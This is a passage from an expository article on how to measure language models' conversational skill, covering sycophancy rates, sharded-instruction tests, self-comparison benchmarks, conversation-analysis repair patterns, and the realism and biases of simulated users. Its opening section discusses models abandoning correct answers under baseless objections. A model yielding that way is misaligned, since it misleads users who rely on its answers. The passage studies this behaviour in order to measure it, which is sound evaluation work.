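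Suppose one model has a warranted rate of 60% and an unwarranted rate of 10%, while another has 90% and 40%. Their overall scores depend entirely on the mixture of challenges in the test:

| Share of challenges that justify a change | Score with rates of 60% and 10% | Score with rates of 90% and 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 84% | 66% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 66% | 84% |

A tester could reverse the ranking just by adding more sound objections. Subtracting the unwarranted rate from the warranted one removes the effect of the mix of sound and baseless objections, and He and colleagues report a difference of this kind. But the difference is 50 points for both models here, even though they suit different uses. The first would frustrate an expert correcting a draft, because it would ignore four good corrections in ten. The second would be a worse choice for answering the public's medical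 questions, because it would give in to four baseless objections in ten. Shapira and colleagues likewise leave open how much weight a model should give to a user's confidence or claimed expertise, because this depends on the model's role and the stakes.

The two rates also help researchers judge attempts to reduce sycophancy. If a new prompt lowers the second model's unwarranted rate from 40% to 20% but also lowers its warranted rate from 90% to 70%, the prompt has only made the model more reluctant to change its mind. A test that used only unsound objections would have shown sycophancy falling by half.

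For a fair comparison, the sound and unsound objections should match in tone, length and whether they name an answer, and differ only in the quality of the reason. Models also change some answers without any objection, so a neutral message asking the model to answer again, like one of Tran's follow-ups, gives a baseline. If a model changes 8% of its answers after the neutral message and 10% after unsound objections, the unsound objections have had little effect.

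Empty challenges such as "Are you sure?" don't fit either rate well. A change of answer is justified if the model checks its work and finds a mistake, but not if it just takes the question as a hint. The final answer alone doesn't show which happened. Reporting these cases separately is safer, using the error correction and error introduction rates that the last section used for unaided revision.

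Much real evidence is neither decisive nor worthless, and two rates based on clear cases don't measure how a model handles it. To measure this, a tester can vary the stated accuracy of a source, as Shapira and colleagues did, and plot how often the model follows it. Two models might both reject a source that is right half the time and accept one that is right 99% of the time, yet respond differently to one that is right 80% of the time. Whether a model should follow the 80% source depends on how sure it had reason to be of its first answer. The tester would therefore also need to estimate how sure the model should have been on each question, for example from how often it is right on similar questions.

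## How can conversational skill be separated from knowledge of the subject?

A model that knows more physics will usually score higher in a conversation about physics, even if it is no better at conversation. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 physics problems right by the end of a discussion, and model B gets 60. If A would have solved 95 of them from a single complete message and B would have solved 62, then A solved 15 fewer through discussion and B only two fewer, so B coped better with the discussion even though A's final score is higher.

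A tester can keep the subject matter the same, change only the form of the exchange, and attribute the difference in scores to the conversation. This attribution is less reliable if other things change along with the form.

### The same task, whole and in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same instruction given either in one message or spread over several. The 2025 version of the paper includes a maths problem about how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs, making 20 an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. Jay gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours.

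The researchers split this problem into five pieces, which they call shards. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four cover Jay's sister, the rate of 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that has seen every shard except the one about melting could reasonably answer three hours, and then has to change its answer to five when it gets that last shard.

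A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them. In each conversation, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per message, choosing whichever fitted best. The system scored any answer in a reply. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the shards ran out, and the best answer counted. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solving school maths problems, describing tables, and summarising documents.

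Splitting an instruction into shards also rewords it, which could lose information. As a control, the researchers joined the shards into a bulleted list and sent them in one message. The 15 models kept 95% of their original score on average, so the rewording did little harm. When the shards arrived one at a time, the models kept only 61%.

Laban and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 90% to 65%. GPT-4.1 came close to those figures on the four tasks scored as right or wrong, falling from 94% to 63%, but most models did worse.

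The researchers ran every instruction ten times in each condition to see how much the results varied. They define *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of the scores, which is roughly how well a model does in its best runs. *Unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, or between good and bad runs. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability, to about 50 points.

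These definitions exaggerate the contrast on right-or-wrong tasks. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction, but in only five when it gets the shards. Its aptitude is 100 in both cases, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Aptitude would be 100 even with only two successes, by the usual way of calculating percentiles. The finding is still useful here because if a model sometimes solves a problem from the shards, its failures on that problem probably aren't due to a lack of knowledge.

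Two further conditions tested whether reminders help. These are GPT-4o's average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks:

| What the user sent | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The whole instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All the shards in one message | 90.9 |
| One shard per message | 59.1 |
| One new shard per message, with all earlier ones repeated | 65.3 |
| One shard per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

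GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in the last condition than in the second, even though the final message contained the same information as the second condition's single message and the model had already had several chances to answer. Something in the earlier exchange must therefore have lowered its score. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, make assumptions about missing details, and then rely on their own wrong answers. The two reasoning models did no better than the others.

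The comparison between models depends on whether the tester measures the loss as a percentage or in points. Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5% of its score and GPT-4.1 kept 61.8%, so they look equally robust by percentage. In points, Llama's average over the six tasks fell by about 19, from 43.3 to 24.5, and GPT-4.1's fell by about 27, from 76.2 to 49.0. A difference in points favours a weak model because it has fewer points to lose.

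Knowledge can also affect the result directly, by making the drop look smaller than it should. A model may recognise a published problem from its first shard or guess a missing detail correctly, and it gets full credit for an early right answer.

The test is also narrower than its title suggests. Laban and colleagues call it a "controlled underspecification stress test", and it mostly measures whether a model can assemble a request from its parts. It doesn't require the model to explain anything or respond to a bad argument. A model that replied "Tell me more" until the last shard arrived would lose almost no points, even though such replies would make for a poor discussion of physics.

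*Found in Conversation* (2026) used this kind of training to teach Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer in the earlier turns, with its own single-message behaviour as the only guide to the final answer. The model's accuracy with split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The training supplied no better answers than the model could already give, so much of the original loss must have come from habits rather than missing knowledge.

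### Do newer models still show the drop?

Newer models also lose accuracy, but the loss is smaller and depends heavily on the task. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found an average drop of 33%, compared with 39% before. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same six kinds of task in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. When the instructions were split, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok scored highest with whole instructions, but Luna's score fell less when they were split. In the original study, GPT-4o's average fell by about 28 points, even though Laban and colleagues counted the best answer in each conversation and Li and colleagues counted only the last. The same model can therefore lose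 quite different amounts in two versions of the test, so it is only safe to compare old and new models within one study.

The control with joined shards is essential because rewording a question can lower scores even when the question isn't spread over several messages. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split questions that require several facts, so that a film became, for example, something made by "whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the right answer. Without access to documents, ten models averaged 23.0 on the original questions and 19.0 on the split ones. Rewording accounted for 2.5 of the four points lost, and spreading the question over several messages accounted for the other 1.5.

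When the models could search a collection of documents first, the two effects sometimes had opposite signs. With a simple keyword search, rewording lowered scores by 11.7 points, but spreading the question over several messages raised them by 5.2, because each message triggered a new search. A tester who saw only the total loss of 6.5 points would have mistaken a search problem for a conversation problem. With searching, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points on average and Gemma-4-31B only 0.7, although Luna scored higher throughout.

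Users also change their minds, which the original test left out. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, start from an ordinary benchmark question and work backwards, inventing earlier messages that lead up to it. In these messages, the user may reveal a detail, such as being vegan, or revise one, such as moving a restaurant search from New York to Brooklyn. The user may also switch tasks, for example from finding a restaurant to booking it. Because the conversation always ends with the original question, the original answer key still works. GPT-5.5's accuracy, in per cent, was:

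| What changed, twice per conversation | School maths | Database queries | Research questions | Software repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (one message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Details revealed | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

In maths, GPT-5.5 lost only three points when details were revealed gradually, but nearly twelve when it had to switch tasks. In Laban's study, gradual disclosure had lowered GPT-4o's score by 26 points on problems from the same maths collection. Part of the improvement is probably real, but part may come from Tack and colleagues splitting the problems into fewer pieces. On the research questions, gradual disclosure still led to a loss of 19 points. Small differences in the table mean little, since there were only 50 software repairs and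 100 questions in each of the two middle columns.

Some scores in this study reflect the set-up more than the model. GPT-5.1 scored 72% on software repairs from a single message but 0% when all three changes occurred, because it repeatedly reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn.

The remaining losses may occur because models misunderstand what the user now wants. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues for this explanation and reports that the drop shrinks greatly when another model rewrites the user's messages as clear instructions. Tack and colleagues also found some support for it. When they asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request, it was right 98% of the time after the user had revealed two details, but 82% of the time after two switches.

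But misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. Restating the full request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's post-switch accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached from one message. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that giving models the correct final request improved their performance but didn't restore it to the single-message level.

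### Comparing a model with itself

In the split tasks, the model needs every message to find the answer. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) instead ends each conversation with a question that makes sense by itself. A model answers this question once after up to seven exchanges on related topics and once with no earlier conversation. GPT-4.1 judges which reply is better. If the conversation makes no difference, the reply given after it should win half the time. A win rate below 50% suggests that the conversation made the model's replies worse.

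Graf and colleagues also compared each model's replies in conversation with GPT-4's replies to the same questions alone. The two win rates, in per cent, rank the models very differently:

| Model | Against GPT-4's single replies | Against its own single replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 | 40.2 |

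Comparing a model's replies with GPT-4's mostly measures general ability. GPT-5 Chat and Llama 3.1 8B score far apart on that comparison, but they have the same win rate when each model's replies in conversation are compared with its own replies alone. Qwen 3 8B was the only one of the ten models tested that did better in conversation than alone. Its replies were still much weaker than GPT-5 Chat's, so the self-comparison doesn't show which model a user should choose.

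A training experiment suggests that the self-comparison measures something besides knowledge. Graf and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 artificial conversations. Its win rate against itself rose from 30.1% to 42.9%, while its score on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. Worse replies to single questions could also raise the win rate, but they don't seem to explain this rise, because the model's score on single questions increased slightly, from 23.9% to 25.1%.

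The method assumes that the same reply is equally good in both settings. In conversation, a good reply often leaves out what the speakers have already covered. Such a reply may look incomplete to a judge that is shown only the final question, as in the single-question benchmark from which Graf and colleagues took their judging instructions. Model judges also tend to favour longer replies. The comparison with GPT-4 corrects for length, but the self-comparison uses a plain win rate, so a model that gives shorter replies as a conversation goes on could lose for that reason alone.

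GPT-4 had also written the earlier replies in these conversations. This gives every model the same history, but it doesn't test how a model continues after its own mistakes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of earlier replies by removing them. Four models answered later messages from real conversations between people and chatbots, with all or only part of the history, and GPT-5 compared the results.

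Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text. Keeping only the last exchange was often as good as keeping the whole history. Removing all the assistant's replies but keeping the user's messages made the answers somewhat worse, and removing the entire history made them much worse. So little history is enough partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages could be answered without any of it.

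Earlier replies can also make a model's later replies worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for mapping complicated data, and later wanted to switch to a similar method, t-SNE. With the earlier code in view, the model copied a setting that didn't suit t-SNE, which caused a bug. Without the earlier reply, it wrote correct code. However, the main experiment used the replies that users had originally received, which the model under test had not necessarily written. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies, removing them often made little difference to quality.

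Li and colleagues ran a similar test with split instructions. They replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, but scores for calling software tools rose by 22.3 points and scores for writing programs fell by 13.3. On the right-or-wrong tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures.

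A model's answer can change whenever it is asked to try again, so Li and colleagues ran a control on 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly. Removing the earlier replies raised its score by about 36 points more than asking for the final answer again did. The effect is large, but they had selected conversations that had gone wrong, where earlier replies were especially likely to be at fault.

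Removing a model's earlier replies can show how much they help or hurt on a task, but it is a poor way to isolate skill in discussion. The model needs to see what it said to answer a user who asks "Why did you say the level stays the same?", and it can't correct itself without an earlier answer to correct. Removing the history would therefore remove part of what the test should measure, along with the distraction.

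### Testing the form of a reply

A test can also ignore whether a reply is true and ask only whether it is the right kind of reply. This idea comes from conversation analysis, a field that studies recordings of everyday talk in great detail. One of its main subjects is repair, or how people deal with trouble in a conversation. Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks set out the standard account in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). They classified repairs by who signals the trouble and who fixes it:

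| Who signals it | Who fixes it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker | Speaker | Someone says that the water level "drops, sorry, stays the same". |
| Speaker | Listener | Someone can't think of the word "displaces", and the listener supplies it. |
| Listener | Speaker | The listener asks "Its own what?", and the speaker repeats "its own weight". |
| Listener | Listener | Someone says that the level drops, and the listener says "You mean it stays the same". |

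Speakers usually get the first chance to repair their own words, and a listener who notices a problem often just signals it and leaves the repair to them. The question "Are you sure?" signals a possible problem and leaves the model to find it. Repair also covers problems other than factual errors, such as a word the listener missed or didn't know.

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 14 patterns of this sort. Each item is a short conversation with the assistant's last turn removed. The model writes the missing turn, under instructions to role-play an ordinary conversation in turns of about one sentence. A model judge then classifies the reply as, for example, an answer, a paraphrase or an acknowledgement. The reply passes if its type is on the pattern's list of acceptable types.

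In one example, the model explains Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance and the user says "Got it." The model passes if it replies "Glad to help clarify!", because the user has signalled that the topic is finished, and fails if it explains the idea again, even correctly. Other patterns test whether the model can define a word it has just used, give an example, repeat itself, or stop when the user says "never mind".

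The basic set has 180 items, 20 for each of nine patterns. Two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, both scored 91.1% on it, while the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 85.0%. Qwen 3B passed 164 items and Haiku passed 153. Ten of those 11 extra passes come from a single pattern, in which the user says something like "What did you say?" and the model should repeat its last turn. Qwen 3B passed 15 of these 20 items and Haiku passed five. Without this pattern, Qwen 3B would score 93.1%, Qwen 7B 95.0% and Haiku 92.5%. These scores are too close to rank the models.

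When models failed to repeat themselves, they had usually paraphrased. In speech this can be a fault, because someone who misses part of a phone number needs to hear the same digits again. In written chat, the previous message is still on the screen, so a user who types "What did you say?" may be surprised by the answer or want a clearer version, and a paraphrase might well be more useful. The gap between Qwen and Haiku therefore matters for a voice assistant, but it is weak evidence that Haiku is worse at written discussion.

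Some of the other failures matter in writing too. A second set of items supplies a document and includes questions that it doesn't answer, to which the model should reply that it doesn't know. Haiku passed 85% of these and Qwen 3B passed 35%. In a third set, users make requests that need further details. Qwen 3B scored lowest on this set, at 62.2%, while Haiku scored 75.6%. When users in this set corrected an earlier statement of their own, Qwen 3B responded appropriately 35% of the time. It is therefore better to report the patterns separately and choose those that suit the medium.

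Even results on a test of form depend partly on knowledge of the subject. The models passed 87% of requests for an example in the basic set, but 69% in the third set, where the topics included financial planning and construction. Moore and colleagues think examples from these specialised areas were harder to produce.

The bigger problem is that the scoring accepts any reply that the judge classifies as an answer, even a wrong one, which is why all seven models passed at least 95% of the basic set's simple questions. Suppose a user asks what happens when ice melts in a glass of water, and then adds, "No, I meant salt water." A model that replies "The level stays the same" would pass because it recognised the correction and answered the new question, even though its answer is wrong.

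## Who should play the other speaker?

The user's turns in a conversation test can be fixed follow-ups, or they can come from a recorded conversation, a simulated user or real people. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people to work with nine models on maths problems and documents, then repeated the conversations with simulated users. The costs below come from their paper, *SimulatorArena*.

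| Other speaker | Control | Realism | Cost per conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed follow-ups | Every model gets the same words | Low, because the messages ignore the model's replies | Almost nothing |
| Replayed conversation | Every model gets the same words | A real person's words, which may no longer fit | One recording, then almost nothing |
| Simulated user | Same instructions, but varying words | Fluent and responsive, but unlike most people | About $0.10 |
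| Real people | Little | Highest, though paid participants often play a role | $5.33 to $6.50 |

Fixed follow-ups work when the message makes sense whatever the model has said, such as "Are you sure?" Their wording can still affect the score, as experiments with SycEval showed. Fixed follow-ups also can't answer questions, so a model that sensibly asks for a missing detail gains nothing by asking.

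### When a recorded reply stops making sense

Recorded messages can't adapt to a new model's replies. Suppose someone mentions two ice cubes, one plain and one with a pebble inside, and asks what happens to the water level in a glass when the ice cube melts. The model asks whether they mean the cube with the pebble, and they reply, "Yes, that one." A tester later replays these messages to a new model, which asks whether the water is fresh or salt. The reply is still "Yes, that one." The next recorded message might be "So why does it fall?", although the new model hasn't said that the level falls. The new model could lose marks for the resulting confusion even though its question was a good one.

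*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes this problem at Meta, where they test models that serve businesses' customers. Their solution is partway between replay and simulation. A language model plays the user, working from the original user's aims and the facts that user supplied. It must raise every aim, one at a time, and add none. It keeps the original wording where it still fits, and answers a question only if the recorded facts contain the answer.

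A tester can also replay a fixed conversation history and score only the next reply, as NC-Bench does. This avoids the mismatch, but the tester can't see what happens after that reply.

### Leaks and drift

A simulated user could answer the question about salt water, but it might also give away too much. Suppose its instructions include the right answer about the pebble, so that it can tell when the model gives it. The model says that the water level stays the same. The simulated user is supposed to ask only that the model check its answer, but it writes, "Are you sure? Doesn't the pebble displace less water once it sinks?" The model corrects itself, and the test wrongly records an unaided correction.

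A simulated user can also fail to follow its instructions. For example, one told to object three times that ice takes up more room than water might accept the model's first explanation. That model would then have faced one objection, while another model may have faced all three.

Simulated users often drift from their goals in long tasks. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) reports that an ordinary simulated user failed to complete 137 of 500 workflows. A model judge classed half of the failures it identified in those conversations as goal drift, such as skipping a step or doing the tasks out of order.

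A tester can forbid the simulated user to leak information, but withholding the information is safer. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) gives its simulated maths user the reference answer and forbids it to reveal, quote or hint at it. That user is still allowed to point out a wrong step, which would be too much help in a test of unaided correction. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), the simulated user has no access to the preferences that the tested model is supposed to work out. In a test of corrections, the tester could give the simulated user one objection at a time and show the answer only to the grader.

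Limiting the simulated user's job also reduces errors. In *MultiVerse* (2026), it only answers requests for clarification, and human reviewers found no broken rules in 97 of 100 conversations. The same paper cites τ²-bench, a test of customer-service models, which found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with an older simulated user and in 16% with a more constrained one.

A simulated user's error rate is higher per conversation than per reply. A manual check in *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found 4 wrong replies among 312, or 1.3%. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 12% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one wrong reply. A simulated user that has to argue about physics can make more kinds of mistakes than one that supplies an address or, as in Laban's experiment, reveals the next piece of an instruction.

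### Measuring the resemblance to people

Simulated users usually write too much. In Dou and colleagues' tutoring conversations, people wrote about 16 words per message, while GPT-4o wrote about 90 when given a basic prompt to play the student and think before writing. Adding a profile of how a particular person interacts reduced this to about 24.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison using τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In τ-bench, a model serves the customers of an airline or a shop, and a program checks whether the model leaves the company's database in the right state. The researchers had 451 people play the customer, with three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. GPT-5.2 was the customer-service agent throughout.

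In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The simulated customer wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns, compared with eight for the person.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues summarise such differences in the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores concern behaviour: the customers' style, how much information they give at once, how they express doubt or ask for clarification, and how they react to trouble. Each of these combines several simple measurements. For a measurement with value M among simulated customers and H among people, the score is

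100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's. The score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The fifth score falls as the difference grows between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

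The best simulated customer, played by DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. A stronger model isn't necessarily better at playing a customer, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The simulated customers were generally too cooperative and gave more information early on. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people and was much more positive than they were about how human the agent seemed and whether it would use the agent again. It was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

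The index is useful for finding faults, but its average can mislead. The rating score is irrelevant if a separate grader assesses the conversations. The behaviour scores also mostly compare averages, so they can miss variation between people. If half the real customers were polite in 30% of their messages and the rest never were, a simulation in which every customer was polite in 15% of their messages would get a perfect score.

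*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares how often different kinds of behaviour occur. Its framework, realsim, covers eight aspects of a conversation, including the user's aims, feedback, emotions, knowledge and spelling errors. It uses about 1,000 real conversations from 16 domains, in which people pursued their own aims rather than playing a role.

For several aspects, the framework measures the distance between real and simulated users as half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. Suppose 80% of real messages contain no feedback, 10% contain praise and 10% contain complaints, while the simulated shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. The distance is half of 30 + 35 + 5, or 35 points. In the study, the distance for feedback was about 45 points when GPT-4o-mini played the user and 27 when GPT-5.2 did. The simulated users gave far more praise than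 real ones. Some of it may have been deserved, because the simulated users were talking to GPT-4o-mini and the real users had talked to earlier chatbots.

Comparing simulated users with real ones separately in each domain reveals faults that an overall comparison could hide. People applying for jobs mostly asked the chatbot to write or change a text, while GPT-4o-mini's simulated applicants asked how to improve one. A test based on those simulated users would measure how well a chatbot gives advice more than how well it writes.

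The two studies seem to disagree about UserLM, a small model trained on real users' messages. It was the closest to real users on most of realsim's distance measures, with a distance of only 7 points for feedback. In the Sim2Real study it scored 62.0, below most of the ordinary models, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Its training data overlapped with the source of realsim's conversations, which probably helped it there. The tasks also differ, because τ-bench gives the customer a detailed brief, which a model may be unable to follow even if it can write like a person.

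More detailed instructions don't reliably help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In Liu, Yun and colleagues' experiment, real users wrote 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 as "a human user" and 2,102 with an invented persona suited to the task. The profiles in SimulatorArena may have worked better because they described how real people behaved.

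### How much the scores change

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of the Sim2Real tasks when people played the customer. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models in that role, reaching up to 77.8%. It was lower with specialised models such as UserLM, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the brief.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) show that the bias also depends on the task and the user. They chose 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, with difficulty measured by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did four tasks each, again with GPT-4o as the agent. The American participants spoke Standard American English or African American Vernacular English and came from three age groups.

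On tasks where GPT-4o had failed all five times with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 39.0% of the participants. The simulation thus underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. The way the researchers chose the tasks explains part of the first result, because a success rate of 0% can only rise, and some of the five failures may have been bad luck. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way.

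The participants in other countries were all aged 18 to 34, so the fairest comparison uses only that age group. The middle column gives the average gap, across difficulty levels, between success rates with simulated and real customers.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Average gap (points) | Success with people (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
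| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

Overall success with the simulated customer was 50.0%, almost the same as with the first group. The overall rates were close because overestimates on some tasks cancelled underestimates on others, but the average gap was 13 points. The difference between the American dialects was larger when all ages were included, with gaps of 11.7 and 20.3 points.

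Lower success with people doesn't always mean the agent handled them badly. The researchers blamed the user alone for 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people, compared with 40.0% of 45 with simulated customers. People misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them. A good agent might catch some of these mistakes by asking for confirmation, but it can't learn about a request the customer forgot to make.

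Changing the model that plays the customer can also change the agent's score. Across all 115 shopping tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. GPT-4o's success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports which model played the customer.

### Can the rankings still be right?

Simulating the other speaker is cheaper than using people and makes models easier to compare. For the price of one human tutoring conversation, Dou and colleagues could run about 59 simulated ones, enough to measure how much a model's performance varies. They could also give every model the same problems and the same simulated students. In their human study, participants chose their own problems, and different people often disagreed about the same model. In about a third of the 34 pairs of people who worked with the same assistant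 on the same maths problem, only one person reached the right answer.

Simulated users are most likely to rank models wrongly when the models differ in conversational skill, which is what the test is meant to measure. Defenders can also accept that simulated scores are too high and argue that the order of the models is still right. That holds if an easy simulated user raises every score equally. Models that succeed with 60% and 50% of people would keep their order if each gained 15 points. But if the better model is ahead because it asks good questions when people are vague, a simulated user who volunteers every detail would remove that advantage, and both models might score 75%.

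The two τ-bench studies can't show whether simulated users rank agents as people would, because people talked to only one agent in each. SimulatorArena has human ratings for nine models. GPT-4o rated the simulated conversations, and Dou and colleagues correlated its ratings with people's. They did this for the nine models and for 27 smaller groups, such as one model's conversations about the hardest problems. A correlation of 1 means that both sets of ratings produce the same ranking.

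| Task and simulated user | Nine models | 27 groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tutoring, basic prompt | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Tutoring, best profile for the groups | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Writing, basic prompt | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Writing, full profile | 0.37 | 0.70 |

The defence works well for tutoring, where even the basic prompt put the models in almost the same order as people did, but it largely fails for writing. People's average ratings for tutoring ranged from 5.6 to 8.4 out of 10, while seven of the nine models scored between 8.4 and 8.9 for writing. With only 51 conversations per model, the human order of those seven is uncertain, so we can't tell from the low correlations whether the simulated order is right or wrong.

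The improvement from profiles in the last column may be partly artificial. GPT-4o extracted each profile from a real conversation, and the profile could include how the person expressed frustration. If the original assistant had caused that frustration, the profile would give the simulated user information about the assistant's faults. The ratings would then agree better even if the simulated user didn't respond realistically to the assistant's actual replies.

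Other comparisons of simulated and real people also support using simulation for coarse rankings more than for fine ones. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries judge four models, then had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulation ranked the models in the same overall order, but it predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow. An answer's position also swayed GPT-4o more than it swayed people.

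*AutoSim* (2026) compares simulated rankings of search systems with an official ranking by NIST, the US standards institute. For twelve systems, the correlation was 0.66, which means the simulated and official rankings put about 55 of the 66 pairs in the same order. Among the six closest systems, they agreed on 10 of 15 pairs in the 2023 data and 14 of 15 in the 2024 data. A judge with no persona ranked the systems about as well as the simulated user did, so the ranking didn't depend on imitating a person.

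*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) likewise found that how easily a classifier could tell simulated search sessions from real ones was almost unrelated to how well the simulated sessions ranked search systems (a correlation of 0.09). Similarity in how far down the results users clicked was a better predictor (a correlation of 0.43 in magnitude). A tester should therefore check that the simulated user matches real users in the behaviour that matters for the task, rather than judge how human it seems overall. For a conversation test, that behaviour would include how readily the user accepts a bad explanation.

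### Checks before the conversations count

The simulated user must first convey the right information. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts a required detail only if the user states or confirms it before the tested model supplies it. Luo and Gao also require that the user add no new aims, stay in character, write clearly and produce stable results when the tested model hasn't changed. For a test of corrections, readers should check a sample of conversations for leaked answers and for objections that are stronger or weaker than intended.

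Discarding faulty conversations can itself bias the results. If a confusing model makes the simulated user drift more often, removing those conversations will make that model look better than it is. The tester should rerun the faulty conversations and report how many there were for each model.

A tester can plant faults in simulated users to see whether a set of measures detects them. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults, such as approving broken work, revealing all the requirements at once or pursuing a different goal. They then applied four existing sets of measures, adapted to conversations in which people build things such as web apps with a model's help. The measures from SimulatorArena detected six of the faults, and those from the Sim2Real study detected none.

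All four sets of measures failed to detect a simulated user that excused one model's errors, although this favouritism changed the models' scores and ranks. A new set by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten faults, but they had designed it in response to these failures, so it still needs testing on faults they didn't plan for. Another simple precaution is to repeat the test with simulated users from different model families and check whether any model does better with users from its own family.

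The last check needs people as the other speaker. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing models broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the models rank in the same order. The smaller set should have enough conversations to separate models with similar scores. In SimulatorArena, 51 conversations per model were not enough to do this for writing. The set should also include people who speak and write in different ways, since an average over one group could hide a gap like the one Seshadri and colleagues found between dialects.

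## How can an open-ended conversation be graded?

An exam marker can compare "12" with a stored answer, but a conversation rarely has one, because many different replies may be equally good. Suppose a user asks why the water level falls when a floating ice cube with a pebble inside it melts. One good reply compares how much water the pebble displaces before and after it sinks. Another good reply, with hardly a word in common, compares the ice to a boat and asks the user to imagine throwing a stone from the boat into a pond.

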